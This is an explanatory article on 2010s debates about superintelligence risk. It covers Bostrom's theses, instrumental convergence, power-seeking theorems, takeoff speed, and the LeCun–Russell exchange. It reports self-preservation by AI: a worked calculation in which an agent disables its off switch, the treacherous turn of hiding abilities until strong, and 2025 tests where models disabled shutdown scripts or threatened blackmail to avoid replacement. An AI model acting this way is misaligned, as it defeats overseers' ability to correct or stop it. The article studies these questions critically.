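# AI Safety Debates in the 2010s: Future Superintelligence and Present Harms

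## What AI could do in the 2010s, and who worried about it

During the 2010s, researchers, philosophers and technology executives argued over whether a future artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people would be dangerous, and whether that prospect deserved attention while AI systems already in use were harming people. The argument reached the public in the middle of the decade, after several striking technical results and the publication of *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defined a *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. None existed, and the best-known AI systems of the time each did a single narrow task.

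In a survey of AI researchers, Bostrom and Vincent Müller named a stage between those systems and superintelligence "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Other writers take the H to stand for "human-level". Because the standard is a typical worker, HLMI falls well short of superintelligence. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes a tyranny that could never end, but not a war that killed millions and from which humanity recovered.

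"Near-term" and "long-term" are more confusing because writers use them in two senses. The first is about when a system arrives. In this sense, near-term issues come from AI already in use or about to be, such as software that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending, and long-term issues come from much more capable machines. The second is about how long the effects last. An issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in the other. For example, a recommendation system running today might alter a country's politics for generations.

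### Three systems

Most of the decade's progress came from machine learning. Programmers give a computer examples and a formula with many adjustable numbers, instead of writing rules for the task, and the computer changes the numbers until the formula's outputs fit the examples. A neural network is such a formula, made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted numbers from the layer below and passes on a result. "Deep" learning uses many layers. In reinforcement learning, the program has no correct answers to copy. It acts, receives a score (the "reward"), and must learn by trial and error which actions raise the score.

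In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, AlexNet, won the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Every group trained on the same 1.2 million or so labelled pictures, and each system had five guesses per test picture. The share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong is the "top-5 error". According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error was 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% for AlexNet, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. (AlexNet's makers reported 15.3% for a version that they had also trained on extra pictures.)

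In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94% and claimed the first published win over a human on this test. The human error of 5.1% was an unreliable benchmark because it came from one annotator, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 pictures for *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014). A second annotator got 12.0% wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated that an "optimistic" human would get 2.4% wrong on a set of 204 pictures, about half the error of that year's winning network on the same pictures. Whether machines had overtaken people therefore depended on which person they were compared with. Many of the human mistakes came from forgetting that a category existed or from failing to tell apart 120 breeds of dog, which few people ever need to do. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* itself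 includes the caveat that a better score on this dataset does not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Its network got about half the test pictures of letter openers wrong. A classifier of this kind could only pick labels from a fixed list, not describe what was happening in a scene.

The second result came from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play video games of the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. The network received the pixels on the screen, the changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of legal joystick actions, with no information about the rules. For each action *a* in a situation *s* it estimated the total future reward that would follow from taking that action and playing as well as possible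 afterwards. The true value of this quantity, *Q\**, obeys the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward *r* plus the value of the best action *a′* in the next situation *s′*, averaged over the possible outcomes. The discount γ makes later points count for less. The program learns without being shown the correct actions. It takes an action, compares its earlier estimate with the reward it received plus its estimate for the new situation, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. It sometimes chooses an action at random to try moves that its current estimates would rule out.

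Successive frames of a game look almost alike, and a network that learns from them in order can get stuck. To avoid this, the program stored its last million steps and trained on random samples of them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely with this memory switched off.

Mnih and colleagues tested their method on seven games. It beat every earlier learning program on six and an expert human on three. Other researchers were impressed that the design and settings stayed the same from game to game. But each game needed its own training run, and a network that had mastered Breakout had no skill at Pong. A larger version in *Nature* in February 2015 covered 49 games and did well on many, but made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player earns the first points only after a long chain of correct moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates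 success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020, with an added controller that managed the learning in the different games.

Go was expected to be harder still, because the number of possible games is enormous and even experts struggle to explain why a position is good. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which divided the problem between two kinds of network. A policy network proposed promising moves, which reduced the number of continuations to examine. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program could judge a line of play without following it to the end. A search procedure combined the two. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion five games to none. Silver and colleagues noted that people had thought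 such a victory was at least a decade away.

AlphaGo's next opponent was Lee Sedol of South Korea, for a decade the leading player in the world. In AFP's *Game over?* (2016) he called himself "confident that I can win at least this time". He lost four games to one in March. AlphaGo could play Go and nothing else, not even chess. Both sides of the later debate used the three results, one because the same few methods kept working on new problems, and sooner than experts had predicted, and the other because every system built with those methods was a specialist.

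### Early warnings and a long silence

The worry about superhuman machines is older than these systems. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published an essay on the consequences of automation. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his warning that, as machines work more efficiently and at a higher psychological level, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Wiener thought machines could exceed some of their designers' limitations. He also advised people to make quite sure that the purpose they give a fast machine is the one they really want, since they may not be able to intervene once it is running.

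Five years later the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but he did not explain how to ensure that it would be.

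Good and other early researchers expected human-level machines soon. When these did not appear, the field entered an "AI winter" of lowered expectations, according to *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018). Most researchers gave up on general intelligence and built programs for particular tasks. Ambitious talk about the future became professionally risky. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote in a 2010 history of the field that his colleagues avoided the subject for fear that they would "risk losing our respectability". Baum adds that nobody could test a claim about machines that did not exist, and that many researchers therefore put such claims outside normal science.

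Researchers tended to avoid the subject, and the record contains little that refutes the worry. One of the few formal discussions took place in 2008–09, when a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading professional society in the field, considered AI's long-term prospects. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, quotes the panel's conclusions. Its members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion but agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

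### Two communities

Most computer scientists avoided the question, and the people who took it up built their own institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and prolific online writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. A philosopher, a cosmologist and a founder of Skype started the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014, run by volunteers in the Boston area under the physicist Max Tegmark.

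The groups studying these risks were small. GiveWell put MIRI's revenue at $1,237,557 for 2014 and the Oxford institute's budget at about $1 million for 2013, and had no figures for the two newer groups. MIRI relied on private donations. Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 was several times what the two older groups spent in a year. The money went to an unusual mix of disciplines. MIRI's work drew on mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy, and GiveWell found that very little of the attention to these risks came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. Baum attributes the presence of so many philosophers and cosmologists to the ethical view that future lives count as much as present ones. On that view, because there may be vastly more future lives, even an unlikely machine that could change the course of civilisation is worth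 studying now.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the community that grew from these beginnings as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to the study of existential risk, to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources) and to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They write that its knowledge spread through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, choose a career on the advice of people they met there, and later read the community's technical papers on its forums.

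Their study is written from a critical standpoint. It appeared in a special issue whose editors, as Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* recounts, object to wealthy industrialists' power over what computer scientists can say. It was also written after 2022, by which time the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had put a lot of money into the field and his exchange had gone bankrupt. In 2014 the community had less money and far less influence on governments. The study's description of the community's habits still fits those earlier years reasonably well, and a more sympathetic observer would recognise much of it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point more mildly, arguing that by building an intellectual world outside the universities, these researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

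The other community was concerned with software already in use. In 2014 a group of computer scientists and social researchers held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning, alongside one of the field's main conferences. Participants examined how programs that learn from past decisions, such as those in lending or hiring, can reproduce the discrimination in those decisions. In 2016 Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google organised AI Now, a symposium in New York on the social effects of AI, as part of a White House series. It became a research institute at New York University the next year. This work was funded differently. The workshop had no institute behind it, and many of the people involved were paid by universities or by the laboratories of large technology companies, which was awkward for critics of the industry.

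Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace this second field, now usually called AI ethics, to older traditions of research on the social effects of algorithms. It gained momentum as deployed systems caused harms that people could document. Its researchers published through ordinary academic channels, and from 2018 they had two conferences of their own, now known as FAccT and AIES. They used statistics, but also interviews and other work with people the systems affected. AI safety researchers more often expressed their problems mathematically, and Bo and colleagues find that the two fields' methods developed largely in parallel.

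The terms people used reinforced this separation. "AI safety" could cover any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that it should. But they find that people in the field have often treated research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Such boundaries affect who reads whose papers and which experts governments consult. Baum calls the two camps "futurists" and "presentists", but acknowledges that some people belong to both.

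Both communities formed when the most impressive AI systems were image classifiers and game players. By late 2026, a single language model can write and repair software, work on research mathematics and carry out computer tasks that take a skilled person hours, without being trained separately for each. Researchers still disagree about whether any system should be called human-level.

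## Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could be dangerous

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the core of his argument in a short paper on how intelligence relates to motivation. *Superintelligence* expanded it to book length two years later. Neither text numbers its steps, but the argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis.
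2. Human values are hard to specify in a form that a machine would pursue, and simple, inhuman goals are easier to build in.
3. Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue similar means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. The first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power that no person or government could stop it.
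5. Good behaviour while a machine is weak does not prove that its goals are good, because a machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong. Bostrom named the later change of behaviour the "treacherous turn".

Conclusion: unless people learn how to control such a machine before they build it, the default outcome is an existential catastrophe.

If the premise about the treacherous turn is true, people could not rely on the obvious safeguard of building the machine, watching it for a while and switching it off if it misbehaves.

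The book does not claim that superintelligence is near, and Bostrom wrote in the preface that no part of his argument depended on a big breakthrough being close or on anyone being able to predict its date. He cited a survey of researchers' forecasts and thought a fast takeoff would make a decisive advantage more likely, but most of the argument is about what a superintelligence would do whenever it came. The argument also does not require the machine to hate people or be conscious. "Want" and "goal" are shorthand for how it selects actions. It predicts what each available action would lead to and takes the one that scores highest on some measure.

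### Intelligence without human values

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A procedure that searches for good plans can serve any goal. A program searching for a way to make as many paperclips as possible needs much the same knowledge of physics, markets and people as one searching for a cure for cancer. Bostrom's other examples were machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

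Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, concedes in *General purpose intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong defends a narrower version, in which high intelligence constrains final goals very little apart from such cases. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe that for some goal no effective algorithm for pursuing it could exist, and that a human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to build one. He also points out that brilliant scientists have differed widely in their ethics, from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners.

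*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates two readings of Armstrong's wording of the orthogonality thesis. The first is that nearly all combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and the second is that an intelligent machine is about equally likely to have any goal. Armstrong's arguments support only the first. Bostrom made the same distinction in a footnote, where he wrote that the thesis is about logical possibility and leaves open how easily anyone could give a superintelligence a particular goal. Designers do not choose goals at random, so the danger depends on the premise that human values are hard to specify.

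In the book Bostrom imagined a machine that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. Changing the goal to "make us happy" does not help much, since the machine could implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant, but argued that it would still care only about the goal they had programmed.

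The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing the book in 2015, thought the problem was much easier than Bostrom did. He suggested choosing some admirable, well-documented people who are now dead and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine would interpret the instruction, so nobody would have to write out human values. But the instruction would still have to govern what the machine does in every situation, and Bostrom thought that nobody knew how to ensure this. Language models have since made Davis's proposal somewhat more plausible. They can give a sensible account of what most people would object to, which no program could do in 2014, but they may still break a rule they can describe correctly.

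### The off switch

The idea behind instrumental convergence comes from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The systems would try to improve themselves, keep their goals unchanged, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He presented the paper at a conference in March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), begins with the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it could not play chess while switched off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, unless its designers had been very careful.

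Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that most people file a tax return, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

A small calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose an agent values only finishing its task, so that success counts as 1 and failure as 0. It will succeed if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. It can disable the switch, at a cost in time and effort that lowers its chance of success by five percentage points. Its expected values are:

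$$\text{leave the switch alone: } 0.80 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 0 = 0.80$$

$$\text{disable the switch: } 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95$$

The agent disables its off switch, even though its designers did not give it the goal of surviving. It will generally do this whenever it expects to lose more from the risk of a shutdown than from preventing one.

This result depends on several assumptions. The agent values only the task, not obedience to its operators. Shutdown means the task fails, because nobody else will finish it. The agent knows about the switch, can disable it, and chooses the option with the higher expected value. Changing one of these assumptions can reverse the result. If the designers subtract 0.20 for tampering, disabling the switch is worth 0.75 and the agent leaves it alone. The agent also leaves the switch alone if there is a 20% chance that people will catch it in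 the attempt and shut it down for good, because disabling the switch is then worth 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

The possibility of getting caught also explains the treacherous turn. If the same agent becomes more skilled, so that its chance of getting caught falls from 20% to 1%, disabling the switch is worth about 0.94, and the agent disables it even though its goal hasn't changed. People who had watched it leave the switch alone a thousand times would have learned only that resistance had not yet been worth the risk. Bostrom had described such an agent in 2012, one that cooperates for as long as cooperation produces more digits of pi than destroying humanity would. In the book he added that a machine might hide its abilities during tests.

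The argument shows that a machine with bad goals could behave well, but not that a well-behaved machine probably has bad goals. If machines with good goals and machines with bad goals are all certain to pass a test, passing it does not change the probability that a machine has bad goals. The argument also assumes that the machine can conceal its aims before anyone notices them. A machine still learning to deceive might try too early and fail, which would warn people.

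Both authors allowed for exceptions. Omohundro said that an agent in a conflict might deliberately give itself a desire for revenge, and let its opponent see this, as a deterrent. Bostrom noted that software able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. He also said that how far an agent would pursue resources depended on its circumstances. A superintelligence without rivals could use almost unlimited matter and energy, if only to build more defences around the thing it cared about, but an agent that lacked the technology to expand easily or faced equally powerful competitors might find expansion not worth the effort. The prediction of unlimited resource-gathering therefore depends on the premise about a decisive strategic advantage.

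Omohundro's claim about systems "of any design" is harder to defend. He cited people's efforts at self-improvement as evidence for it, but *AI prediction case study 5* objects that many people make no such efforts and that some sacrifice mental ability for other pleasures. Omohundro's argument assumes either that advanced AI systems would have different motives from these people or that these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

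### What the mathematical models prove

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both worked with Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, tried to turn these arguments into theorems. Their model divides the universe into separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and its options in each region depend on the resources it has assigned there. Each region's final state has some value to the agent, and the agent follows the plan with the highest total value.

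Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, so that no state of that region is worth more to it than any other. The region may still contain something useful. Let *u* be the best total that the agent can reach in the other regions without any additional resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent can extract resources from *i* by actions that pay for themselves, and those resources allow a plan elsewhere worth more than *u*, then every optimal plan includes taking resources from *i*. A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the region a little. If the best and worst states of the region differ in value by Δ*u*ᵢ, the agent still takes its resources whenever they allow a plan *b* elsewhere for which

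$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$$

They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe" in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently turns it into a disordered X and releases one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region reading 0000 and is indifferent to one reading 1010. If it leaves the second region alone, it must burn two bits of the first to flip the other two, and it finishes with two 1s. If it burns all four bits of the second region, it finishes with four. Anyone living in the second region who valued the pattern 1010 would be left with XXXX. Making the agent care about that region might not save the pattern either, because the agent would then want 1s there.

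In the model, an agent with plenty of resources in space still gains by taking Earth's, unless taking them uses up more than it yields. This is a reply to critics who expected a powerful AI to ignore people because space contains so much more energy than Earth. The agent does trade with people, as other critics expected, but only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the proofs are easy and will look trivial to anyone Omohundro had already persuaded. Their agent always finds the best plan, but real programs rely on approximations, and the model cannot predict when such a program would discover a plan of this kind. The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. Because only final states have value in the model, the theorems do not cover an agent that follows a rule about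 how to act, such as never taking what belongs to someone else.

In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Alexander Turner and four co-authors instead asked what share of possible goals would favour a given choice. For example, a machine might face two doors. The first leads to shutdown, and the second leads to a room from which the machine can reach any one of three other outcomes. If the four outcomes receive values at random, the best one is behind the second door three times in four, so three-quarters of goals favour staying in operation.

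Turner and his co-authors proved general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, the standard models of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. When one choice keeps open a copy of every option the other choice offers, plus others, most reward functions favour it. There are exceptions, such as a machine that gets its highest reward for shutting down, which will shut down if it behaves optimally. The theorems apply to optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward. They do not show that training produces systems that follow such policies, or that designers choose rewards that resemble a random draw.

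The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also drew goals at random and reached a more sceptical conclusion. His draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, later published as "Instrumental Divergence", separates Bostrom's claim that resources would be useful to have from his claim that an agent would rationally try to get them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he does not try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to hoard resources.

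Gallow counts any assignment of numbers to the ways the world could turn out as a possible set of desires, and asks what can be predicted about an agent from its rationality alone when its desires are unknown. He finds that such an agent would be biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected, towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards choices that give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He thinks these results support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

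The bias towards having more choices later resembles Turner's result, and Gallow grants that it may coincide with seeking survival or power in particular decisions. The importance of his other findings depends on the random draw of desires, which treats a desire for one's own destruction as no less likely than a desire to play chess. People who build a machine for a long task choose from a much narrower set of goals, and staying in operation helps with most of those. But this also counts against Bostrom, since a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do it than to want something bizarre. Gallow raises that possibility but sets it aside for the sake of argument.

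Even a flawless theorem about power-seeking would establish only one step of the case for catastrophe. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes a longer version of that case, based on work by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. This version also requires that there be strong incentives to build powerful systems, that safe systems be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use, and that a failure be large enough to disempower all of humanity.

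### Could a superintelligence think better of its goals?

Vincent Müller, Bostrom's co-author on the survey of researchers, later criticized the argument with the philosopher Michael Cannon. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They also accept the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they object that "intelligence" means something different in the two claims. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, and a superintelligence would escape human control because it had more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. People, who have general intelligence, sometimes reconsider their goals and change them, and Müller and Cannon see no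 reason why a more intelligent machine could not do the same.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. According to the standard argument, it would realise that it cannot win at Go if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it would apparently never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. They argue that a program would have to consider things beyond the board to threaten humanity, and that if it can consider electricity supplies and human opponents, it ought to be able to consider its own goal.

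The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already reviewed both of Bostrom's theses in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018). He considered objections based on self-referential goals, a physics argument from Max Tegmark, the messiness of human motives, and moral realism (the view that some moral claims are objectively true). He found these objections far from conclusive, but thought the theory's predictions deserved caution.

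Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could think about its goal but would need a standard for judging the alternatives. If a paperclip-making machine considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would still judge that goal by the number of paperclips it would lead to. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would not switch. It could understand that killing everyone would cause suffering without having any reason to stop.

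A paperclip-maximizing machine could still change its goal if it received a good enough offer. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine rewrites its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips than refusing.

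Häggström acknowledges a circularity in this reply, which assumes that stable final goals are possible. The assumption could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but cannot rule it out, so he concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Objective morality might not favour people either. Bostrom had considered that the right thing to do might be to maximise pleasure, in which case a moral superintelligence might turn human bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

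Häggström has the stronger argument on the main point, because a machine that could outplan people in every practical matter would be dangerous whether or not its abilities count as general intelligence. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly. But Häggström's reply works best for an agent with one clearly defined final goal. He argues that people have changes of heart partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. A trained neural network may also lack a clearly defined final goal.

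### LeCun and Russell on the coffee robot

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, AI lacks a survival instinct because, unlike animals, it never needed to evolve. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed when LeCun shared the article on Facebook.

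Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's best-known textbook, replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's optimal plan includes pressing the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation and said the robot needed no hatred, lust for power or survival instinct to act this way. The example is the off-switch calculation with no penalty for resisting, so even a tiny chance of interference is enough to make the robot press the button.

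LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but he thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them open-ended goals without safeguards. He argued that nobody builds cars without brakes, and that designers could likewise include terms in the objective to rule out bad behaviour, adding more when something unexpected happened. If that failed, they could build a second machine specialised in stopping the first. He also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself.

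Bostrom had considered a similar point in 2012. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that there are 32, because it can always become slightly more certain. It would keep gathering resources to do this as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. A small penalty for using time or energy would stop the checking, so the example supports both LeCun's belief in safeguards and Bostrom's worry about leaving them out.

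It is less clear whether safeguards would hold. Omohundro had discussed giving a machine a revulsion against changing its own code to stop it from modifying itself, but the machine might build another agent to run the improved code. A penalty in the objective can only rule out what its designers manage to describe, and a more capable machine can find more ways to reach the same result.

Zador questioned whether attacking people would be a robot's best plan, since they would retaliate. He argued that a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation could instead protect its off switch with an impenetrable force field. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

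LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, because capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system connected to billions of people. The episode also supports LeCun, since the company noticed and changed the objective. But Facebook could correct its software easily because the software had no means of resisting, and Russell was worried about machines that would resist being corrected.

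Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem of misaligned goals, while Russell would not accept the remaining existential risk. This is a fair account of much of the disagreement, although nobody in the exchange had a method for estimating the probability. Bengio also worried that one greedy or careless person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* agrees more often with Russell and Bengio, but warns that the exchange was so confused that it could disorient a newcomer.

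### Self-preservation in language models

In 2019 this argument concerned imaginary robots, but researchers have since tested how language models respond when they read that someone plans to shut them down. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems and told them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. Some models disabled the script, and in a smaller number of runs one model did so despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The same year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed models from several developers in a simulated office, where emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair.

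Critics reply that the researchers wrote these scenarios to leave a model few other ways of reaching its goal. Models also learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be shut down, and may be continuing such a story. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the shutdown test and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths problems. In their view, the models had been trying to follow ambiguous instructions.

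As Russell had argued, a model needs no survival instinct to disable a script so that it can finish its maths problems. If it stops doing so after a clearer instruction, it is behaving much as LeCun expected well-designed machines to. Such tests are weaker evidence about the treacherous turn, because a model that recognised the test and had something to hide would have a reason to pass.

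## How fast would machine intelligence grow? Hanson against Yudkowsky

A machine's failed attempt to deceive people would warn them, but the warning would help only if they had time to act on it. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky used a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, to debate how much time people would have. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, later published the exchange as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" meant a sudden leap in a machine's abilities.

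Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about what Bostrom later called the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by watching it fail and correcting the design. In a takeoff of a few days, the first serious failure might involve a machine that people could no longer switch off. Speed also affects who gains control. Suppose one project leads its nearest rival by six months. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligence before the rival's takeoff begins. If it lasts twenty years, the rival reaches every stage six months later, and the lead may be worth little.

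Both men expected machines to transform the world. In a blog post on the book, Häggström (2013) wrote that they disagreed about the details. Hanson thought people would learn to copy human brains into software, which would quickly upend the labour market and the economy. Yudkowsky took more seriously the possibility that one AI would improve itself until it could take over the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours.

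### Yudkowsky: a loop that had never closed

Yudkowsky built on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Throughout recorded history, people have improved their tools and institutions with the same kind of brain. A better microscope helps a biologist discover more, but it doesn't make the biologist cleverer. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be different, because each gain would also improve the system looking for the next one.

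He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away while each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly less than one other atom to split, and grew by itself once that average rose slightly above one. A program might likewise improve itself for years with disappointing results, then keep improving on its own after one modest change.

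Yudkowsky cited the difference between humans and other apes as evidence that large gains in intelligence might come easily. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, and the lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. Yet humans now decide whether chimpanzees survive. He added that natural selection does not seem to have taken longer and longer to produce each advance in the hominid brain, as it would have if each improvement had been much harder than the last.

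The changes in this comparison took millions of years, so it gives no timetable for machines. It also leaves out culture. A person who grew up alone would invent very little, and people can build aircraft because they inherit what millions of others have learned. This fits Hanson's account of progress better than Yudkowsky's.

### Hanson: many small innovations

Hanson started from economic history. In "Economics of the Singularity", an article from the same year, he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every thousand years under farming, and about every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of that size would make it double in weeks or months. So he too expected rapid change, but he thought the whole economy would speed up together, as it had before. Britain industrialised first and gained great power from it, but other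 countries copied its methods, and no single factory outgrew the rest of the world economy.

He also imagined a company called UberTool, which asks investors for money to develop a set of tools that help to improve one another. It promises that the tools will soon let it take over most of the world economy. Hanson thought investors would be right to doubt this, because there are thousands of kinds of tool and improving one does little for most of the others. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had tried something similar in the 1960s with a laboratory that used its own inventions to become better at inventing. Its work changed how people use computers, but it did not get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak to test the idea, because it improved his staff's screens but not their brains.

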